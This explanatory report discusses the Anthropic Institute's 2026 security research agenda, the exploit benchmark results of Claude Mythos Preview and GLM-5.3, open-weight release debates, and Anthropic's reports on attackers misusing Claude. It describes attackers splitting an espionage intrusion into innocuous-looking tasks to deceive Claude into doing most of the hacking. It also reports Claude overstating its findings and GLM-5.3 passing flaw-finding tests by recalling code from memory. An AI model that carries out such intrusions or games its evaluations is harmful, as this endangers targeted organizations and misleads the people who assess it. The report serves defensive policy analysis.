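# The Anthropic Institute's Research Agenda on Security Threats from Advanced AI (May 2026)

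## The Anthropic Institute and its six questions about security threats

The Anthropic Institute is a research unit inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. It studies how powerful AI affects jobs, security and society, and publishes what it learns. The company launched it on March 11, 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). On May 7, the company published the questions the institute plans to study. Six of them are security questions about how people might use AI to attack, spy on or repress others, and how a society can prepare.

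Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders and its Head of Public Benefit, leads the Institute. It began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, drawn from three existing teams. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in practice. Economic Research studies its effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, including dangerous abilities. Anthropic's launch announcement also named three new hires, one to work on AI and the rule of law and two on economics, so the security questions fall mostly to existing staff.

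Anthropic expects many of those questions to determine what the Frontier Red Team researches. Before the launch, the team had used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can abuse. It then tested whether the model could write exploits, or working ways to abuse such flaws, by itself. In late November 2026, the four newest articles on the team's web page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, still all dealt with software or cryptography. The team described its subjects there as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, without naming biology.

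Anthropic justifies doing this research inside a company by saying that the Institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", frontier systems being the most capable of their day. This access helps security research because a company can test a model months before its public release and can find an attacker's requests in its own records, where an academic would have to guess. But those records cover only the company's own products. It loses sight of an attacker who switches to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

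The Institute's researchers also report on their own employer, and the Institute's head, Clark, has a large stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* put his holding at about 242 million shares before Anthropic's stock-market listing. When the Institute launched, eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* proposed a fair test, which was whether Anthropic would let the findings change what it does.

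### The premise: abilities arrive together

The May agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), covers four areas: how AI spreads through the economy, threats and resilience, how AI systems behave and affect people once in use, and AI's growing role in research, including research on AI itself.

The second area, "Threats and resilience", rests on the claim that many of a model's abilities improve at once. A model that gets better at biology also gets better at creating biological weapons, and a model that programs well also hacks well. Such abilities are called dual-use because they serve both helpful and harmful ends. To repair a program, for example, a model has to follow how the code handles its input and notice where the handling goes wrong. Someone trying to break in needs the same skill. The defender then writes a patch to remove the flaw, while the attacker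 writes an exploit to take advantage of it. A developer can therefore make a model good at hacking when the aim was only to make it good at programming.

The claim is less certain for biology, and Anthropic's wording is inconsistent. In the area on AI research, Anthropic writes that advances in coding "have led to" dual-use cyber capabilities but that scientific advances "may lead to" biological ones. In the security area, it states both as fact. The cautious version seems better, because a model can test an exploit on a computer in seconds, while making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, and a model's score on a biology exam is only indirect evidence of that.

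If the premise holds, a developer cannot leave out the harmful knowledge and keep the rest, so it has to sort requests instead. Developers usually do this with a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the forbidden ones. Because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, a classifier will sometimes block legitimate users. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Anthropic's admission in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that safeguards against attackers can also obstruct defenders and researchers, and that the review for letting verified users through can take days or weeks.

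Classifiers also do nothing about models that other people run, which is a good reason for the area's title to include resilience. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, wherever the attack comes from, and it does not depend on every developer being careful. Anthropic hopes that a better understanding of the threats will make resilience easier to build.

### The six questions

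Anthropic groups the questions under three headings. Half of them fall under "Assessing risk and dual-use capabilities", starting with *observing dual use*. Tools that improve health and education can also enable surveillance and repression, and the Institute asks whether and how anyone can build instruments to detect this. The question covers detecting misuse but not how to respond to it.

Under *Pricing risk*, the Institute asks which market-driven approaches would make society more resilient to foreseeable threats, such as better AI cyberattacks, and whether new ways of pricing risk, new technical tools or new organizations could be in place before those threats arrive. Insurance is the obvious candidate, because an insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to fix their systems early. But insurers have to estimate future losses to set premiums, and past losses are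 a poor guide to the damage from AI abilities that did not exist a year ago.

*Offense-defense balance* is the broadest of the six questions. It covers whether AI will structurally benefit attackers in fields like cyber and biology, and whether it does so in conventional fields too, for instance as armed forces build it into command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their troops. It also covers how AI will change the character of human conflict. The word "structurally" matters because attackers' advantage could be temporary. If they gained for two years while defenders worked through a backlog of old flaws, and then lost the advantage, that period would be damaging, but it would not show that AI favors attack in the long run.

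The heading "Establishing risk mitigations" covers *crisis planning* and *faster defense*. On *crisis planning*, Anthropic cites the Cold War hotline between the American president and the Kremlin and asks what comparable infrastructure a crisis involving AI systems would need. It adds that such a hotline might connect a company and a state, or two companies. This extension is sensible because the first people to notice an AI system doing something alarming may well work for its developer.

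*Faster defense* addresses the problem that AI abilities can advance in months, while regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators take years to respond. The Institute asks how to close that gap, and whether automated patching, AI-based threat detection, and response teams or supplies placed in advance can match the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks. It also asks how best to roll out these defenses. Rollout matters because a hospital stays vulnerable until it installs a patch, however quickly the flaw was found.

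*Surveillance* is the only question under "Intelligence capabilities for surveillance". The question is how AI changes the way surveillance works, and whether it will make surveillance cheaper, more effective, or both. A government learns more about the people it already watches if surveillance becomes more effective, and it can watch people it never had enough analysts to monitor if surveillance becomes cheaper.

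The six questions call for different kinds of answers. *Observing dual use* is a measurement problem, and a working instrument would settle it. *Offense-defense balance* and *surveillance* require predictions, though early cases can already count for or against an answer. *Pricing risk* and *crisis planning* are about designing institutions, which research alone cannot make work. A hotline, for example, is useful only if the other party has agreed to answer it. *Faster defense* is also mostly a design question, but it depends partly on a prediction. Anthropic asks whether the asymmetry between attack and defense is structural, which is the same question as *offense-defense balance*, and if it is, even excellent institutions will only limit the damage. Measurement matters to the other five questions too, because if misuse cannot be observed, insurers have little to base prices on and forecasters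 have little to check their forecasts against.

### Threats that get no question

The threats Anthropic names are biological weapons, hacking, surveillance and repression, and the use of AI in military command. No question deals with chemical weapons or with influence operations, which are organized and often covert campaigns to sway what the public believes. Nuclear weapons come up only in the comparison with the Kremlin hotline. The phrase "domains like cyber and bio" leaves room for other domains, but the Institute does not say which.

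The omission of influence operations is odd because on the Institute's own web page, Anthropic describes the same research area by asking how misuse of AI could "threaten or fracture social cohesion". None of the six questions addresses this. The closest question is in another area of the agenda, where the Institute asks what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models. That question is about ordinary use, which need not involve propaganda.

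No question covers model theft either. A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring, so theft would undo much of what *observing dual use* might achieve. Open-weight models raise the same problem without theft, but they appear in the agenda only once, in a question about which countries and firms adopt AI.

Some other topics are missing from the six questions because the agenda covers them elsewhere. The area on AI research includes the danger that humans lose control of AI systems as those systems help build their successors. In that area, the Institute also asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The results would be useful to anyone working on *crisis planning*.

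### What the Institute promised, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Along with the questions, Anthropic committed the Institute to publishing research on which parts of society most need investment in resilience against new threats from AI, and to shaping Anthropic's own decisions, including how it releases its technology. As an example of the latter, Anthropic cites the analysis of cyber threats that feeds into Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with Claude before attackers do. The Institute also hopes to develop partnerships and early warning systems. The agenda sets no deadlines or measures of success for the security work, and it includes no veto over releases. Anthropic's rules on catastrophic risk are in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its proposals to governments are in a June 2026 framework.

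The agenda names one body outside the management that should receive the findings, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become an important input to the Trust, and says the two developed the agenda together. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The company concluded that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the Trust as the remedy and describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually most of them.

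It reached that majority on April 14, 2026, about three weeks before the agenda appeared, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The Trust then had three members, according to R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026). One was Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. By October it had four, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026): Fontaine, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah as chair, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs, a member of a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee when Anthropic wrote the agenda, had left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer.

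If a security finding reached the trustees, they could advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but their formal power is over who sits on the board, which is a slow way to settle a dispute about a single release. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the Trust to deal with extreme events, and one of its examples was making sure that leaders give future models "nation-state level security". Protecting the models has therefore been within the Trust's remit since 2023, but the agenda meant to inform the Trust has no question on the subject.

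The Trust's majority is also weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the Trust fills four of seven board seats, but that one of the four was empty in early October and the chief executive breaks ties. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, confirms the Trust's right to elect most directors and gives the co-founders together 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Institute's findings have a more direct route, at least on paper. The Standard's *Who controls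 powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and loops lists both among the directors the Trust elects.

Anthropic offers funded four-month fellowships, with mentors from the Institute, to outsiders who want to work on one or more of the questions. It also said it would revise the agenda as evidence and comments came in. As of August 23, 2026, the page still listed May 7 as its last update.

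## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: models that find and exploit software flaws

Researchers can study the *offense-defense balance* more directly in hacking than in biology or war, because they can give a model a flawed program and count how often it breaks in. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from two models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected partners, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to matching Mythos Preview.

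### What Mythos Preview could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested the model on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs the programs inside web pages. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, and in 29 more cases it got control of the processor's registers, which is most of the way to a working exploit. The team also ran Mythos Preview on about a thousand open-source projects. It achieved a control-flow hijack on ten fully patched programs, meaning it could redirect them to instructions of its own choosing, while Opus 4.6 never got beyond a crash.

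Anthropic designed both of those tests itself. By May, academic researchers had built harder ones, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the model's results on them. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows roughly where to look, and has to build an exploit. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code inside the V8 process. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, with three tries at each flaw in each of two versions of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two, and no other model did so on any.

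One of those exploits impressed Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark who has reported more than 20 browser flaws. Mythos Preview had carried out a plan that Lee and a colleague had once discussed and dropped as too complex. Overall, Lee said in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, the model works like a fairly competent browser security researcher. Its full run of 122 attempts cost about $36,400, or roughly $300 an attempt, compared with $25 for GPT-5.5.

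A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw 157 times (17 percent), and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The testers had switched off several standard protections, so both rates would probably be lower against software in normal use.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden token. Before April 2025, no model could finish any task at that level. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human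 would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May, a month after the first results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

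AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though two models are too few to tell whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

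### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It warned that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. All of the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the hacking ability was emergent and had developed faster than expected.

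That is only weak support for Anthropic's premise that abilities arrive together, because Z.ai had also deliberately let the model practice cyber tasks. Mythos Preview is a better example, because Anthropic says its hacking skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without explicit security training.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had reached the public. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 achieved a full control-flow hijack on 4 percent of tasks, against 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, published in August and listed in My Big Plunge's *China's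 Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, allow a rough comparison on two more measures.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Who tested GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 56 of 410 attempts | 50 of 410 attempts | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, average score | 62% (9.9 of 16 abilities) | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Anthropic's internal test, full hijacks | 6% | 4% | Anthropic |
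| ExploitGym, successes within two hours | 157 | 105 | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3 is behind in every row, by between a tenth and a third. The ExploitGym comparison is the least exact because Z.ai adjusted the time limits to account for the model's speed.

The first row isn't directly comparable with the spring result, in which Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 flaws. The spring result counts a flaw as exploited if any try succeeded, while the September result is the share of all tries that succeeded. A model that succeeds on one try in seven can still exploit half the flaws if it gets several tries at each. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the lower figure to one who gets a single try before the victim notices.

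Anthropic's staff also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit from two N-days, which are flaws already public but still open on machines that nobody has updated. This took eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Anthropic also found the model's safeguards weak.

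### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the model's weights two weeks later, and after that it could no longer control who used the model. Measured to that release, Anthropic's lead was about 143 days, or a little under five months. Anthropic had expected a longer lead. On May 22, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but it took about 14 weeks.

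The US government's estimate is close to this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, published its assessment on September 17. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models. Four months before mid-August is mid-April, when Mythos Preview was new.

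In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models depends on the test. On AISI's tests, it lasted only weeks. GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4 percent of the expert tasks. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, with 21 flaws to two.

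Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also finished The Last Ones before GLM-5.3 appeared. It succeeded once in ten attempts in July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Moving through a badly defended network and writing a browser exploit are evidently separate skills, and open-weight models caught up sooner on the first.

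The gap between release dates also understates the American laboratories' technical lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months and very likely have better models in-house. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month when it announced the model. These delays matter for judging which country's laboratories are ahead, but the date that matters to a hospital waiting for a patch is when an attacker could download the weights.

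By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's own comparison of that model with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding known flaws (84.5 to 83.8 percent on the CyberGym benchmark) but much lower at exploiting them (54.4 to 78.0 percent on ExploitBench).

The security company Irregular found an even wider gap on longer attacks. It tests models on simulated break-ins that draw on real incidents and require many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, The Straits Times reported in October, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. An attacker using an open-weight model in late 2026 therefore had roughly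 the abilities that Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release, but the best models were still well ahead.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. ExploitBench also makes the task easier than a real attack by specifying which flaw to exploit, and a model may have seen some of the flaws in training because they are public.

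Irregular found direct evidence of this last problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that remembers the original file can spot the planted flaw by noticing what has changed.

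That trick fails on a flaw nobody has found yet, because the remembered version contains the flaw too. The result therefore casts doubt on flaw-finding scores, some more than others. In some runs, the memory only supported a finding the model had already reached. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models. The previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's staff found with GLM-5.3 are better evidence, but they come from a few sessions with expert help and don't provide a success rate.

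The tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI capped each network attack at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models it compared in July.

The samples are also small. A difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be luck. Anthropic's internal test used 100 randomly chosen tasks, so GLM-5.3's 4 percent is four successes. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had none, but that difference could also be chance. The case that GLM-5.3 belongs near Mythos Preview depends on several tests agreeing.

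High scores also do not show how much an attacker gains from using a model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models. None of these tests measured this gain, known as uplift, which would have required a comparison group of people working without a model.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its assessment of GLM-5.3, a cheaper competitor, because it sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* raised the possibility, which it called speculation, that the report reflects hostility to open weights among companies that are losing customers to them. But the main finding does not depend on trusting Anthropic. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 is about as close to Mythos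 Preview as it is in Anthropic's, and CAISI and Irregular each called GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model they had tested.

Anthropic's choice of comparison model deserves more suspicion. GLM-5.3 looks almost level with the frontier when compared with a model from April, but Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5 shows how far the frontier had moved since then.

### Open weights: who gains more

The main argument against releasing the weights of such a model is that the release cannot be undone. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, ban a user, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights.

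After GLM-5.2 was released in June, the security researcher Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who wanted an AI agent for long tasks had until then faced serious friction. Saxe expected that friction to disappear and an underground market to grow around open-weight models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords.

Cost is a weaker barrier than it may seem. Tom's Hardware estimated that generating 100 million tokens on a private copy of GLM-5.3 would take eight rented high-end chips eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, which would put off an amateur. That estimate assumes the chips handle one request at a time, whereas commercial providers handle many at once. Much of what a hacking agent processes is also text it reads, which costs less than text it writes. At Z.ai's list prices, AISI put a 100-million-token attack run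 on GLM-5.2 at about $46, roughly half the price of the same run on Opus 4.6. A criminal group whose members shared a few machines would pay more than that, but probably far less than $8,422 a run.

The argument in favor starts with the defenders whom Anthropic's restricted release left out. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams instead of staying with a few closed-model companies. Saxe, despite the alarm about attackers, agreed that keeping Mythos from most defenders was a mistake. A bank or a hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines and check its code without sending it to an AI company, and no provider can change or discontinue the model. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

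Z.ai offered some evidence of this. It says it worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. When it announced the model, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the flaws and was still notifying the affected projects about others. The number of flaws found is impressive, but it is weak evidence of protection until the projects have fixed them.

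Much of the disagreement is about whether vetting keeps out more attackers than defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai limited access only for the two weeks before it released the weights. Vetting favors defenders because software maintainers, unlike extortionists, can usually register under their real names. It favors them less if the approved list is short, if approval takes weeks, or if it excludes volunteers and foreign firms.

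Open release therefore looks safest after defenders have had time to use a comparable model and install the repairs. The two-week delay gave Z.ai's chosen partners some of that time, but most of the head start came from Anthropic's restriction, which benefited only the organizations on Anthropic's list.

### Why more effort may help attackers first

None of this settles whether AI "structurally" favors attackers, as the agenda puts it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides put in more effort, the increase in many settings favors attackers at first and defenders later. In a land war, a small defending army leaves gaps in its line, and an invader can send more troops through them as its army grows. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole line. In software, the gaps are flaws that the attacker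 has found and the defender has not.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *x* of them. The attacker finds 100·*x*. The defender has also found a share *x* of those, leaving the attacker with 100·*x*·(1−*x*) flaws to use. At *x* = 0.1 that is 9, at 0.5 it is 25, and at 0.9 it is 9 again. Better tools for both sides give the attacker more usable flaws until each side finds half of the total, and fewer after that.

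This assumes the defender fixes every flaw as soon as it finds it, which is far from what happens in practice. If the defender fixes only a share *p* of the flaws it finds, the attacker keeps 100·*x*·(1−*p*·*x*). With *p* at one half, the attacker's total never falls as *x* rises.

| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Left if the defender fixes all it finds | Left if the defender fixes half |
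|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |

More effort on both sides starts to favor the defender only when *x* passes 1/(2*p*), and *x* is a share, so it cannot be larger than 1. If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, more effort on both sides therefore always leaves attackers with more flaws. In this model, the long-run advantage of defense depends on repair at least as much as on discovery.

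The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently has the opposite effect. Two people running the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws, so a defender's fixes remove flaws the attacker could have used. This is a point in favor of open weights, which let defenders search with the same AI model as attackers. The mathematical model also holds the number of flaws at 100, although programmers and AI systems keep writing new code, and it treats all flaws alike, although one serious flaw may be all an attacker needs.

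Evidence from 2026 suggests that software is still in the early stage that favors attackers. Within weeks, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders had evidently been far from finding them all. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched in April, according to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's assessment, though they had been discovered very recently. Anthropic wrote in the same assessment that attackers may have the advantage during the transition, but that defenders should have it in the long run, which is the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

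A head start can let defenders find a larger share of the flaws than attackers do. If attackers find a tenth of 100 flaws and defenders find half, attackers have 5 usable flaws, instead of the 9 they would have if defenders also found only a tenth. If attackers then get an equally good model and also find half, they have 25, unless defenders have used the extra time to find more. If defenders have found 80 percent by then, attackers have 10.

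Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, the think tank headed by the Anthropic trustee Richard Fontaine, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that new AI abilities could tip the balance toward attackers but that government policy can shift it. In the worked example, giving trusted defenders early access raises the share of flaws they find before attackers catch up, and paying for maintenance of neglected open-source software raises the share they fix.

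## Attackers who used Claude: espionage, extortion and 832 banned accounts

The best public evidence of how attackers use AI models comes from Anthropic's records of Claude usage. The company described an espionage campaign in November 2025, published a study of 832 banned accounts in June 2026, and described more hacking cases that September. All of these attackers used generally available models, not Mythos Preview.

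### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, which Anthropic did not name, and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

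The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which they deceived about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as looking for ways in, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by its value to a spy. Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

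The percentage leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The percentage also seems to measure activity, since Anthropic based it on the volume and pace of requests, and some of that activity was worthless. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

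The attackers extracted private data, created hidden accounts for later use, and apparently passed their access on to other teams. Anthropic gave no estimate of the losses.

Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker, and that the methods were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs that had agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had to step in. The researcher Daniel Card called the whole thing a "marketing stunt" in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A column in SC Media pointed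 out that such disclosures usually come with statements from victims and governments and with independent analysis.

Beaumont's point about ordinary methods is consistent with Anthropic's own statement that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. They disagree about whether automating those methods matters, which it does if it lets one operator do the work of ten people. Easterly's objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic did not publish the details needed to check its claim that the attack ran "without substantial human intervention". The day after its announcement, Anthropic also corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests, often several per second.

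Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice them. Saade guessed that they wanted attention. If so, the campaign is a poor guide to how spies who want to stay hidden use AI.

### The 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a much larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account had done with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, which let them show at which stage of an attack people used the model. They did not identify the account holders, estimate how much of the work Claude did, or add up the damage.

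The attackers mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3 percent) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. The typical attacker in this group used Claude very differently from GTG-1002.

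The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up three things: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added, an account can score well above zero without a known victim. The score measures how worried a defender should be and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

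Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to that rise, and the techniques themselves changed much less than the scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Use for finding accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9 percent and use for phishing fell 8.6 percent. The full study calls this shift subtle, but Anthropic's summary lists the move to later stages of an attack among its main conclusions. Either the scores reflected something the catalog doesn't record, such as how well attackers chained the steps together, or Anthropic had learned more about the accounts it was scoring.

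GTG-1002 is the paper's main evidence that the catalog misses something. It received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The paper concludes that the automation built around the model made it dangerous. That is plausible, but one campaign is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Spies and extortionists in the September 2026 report

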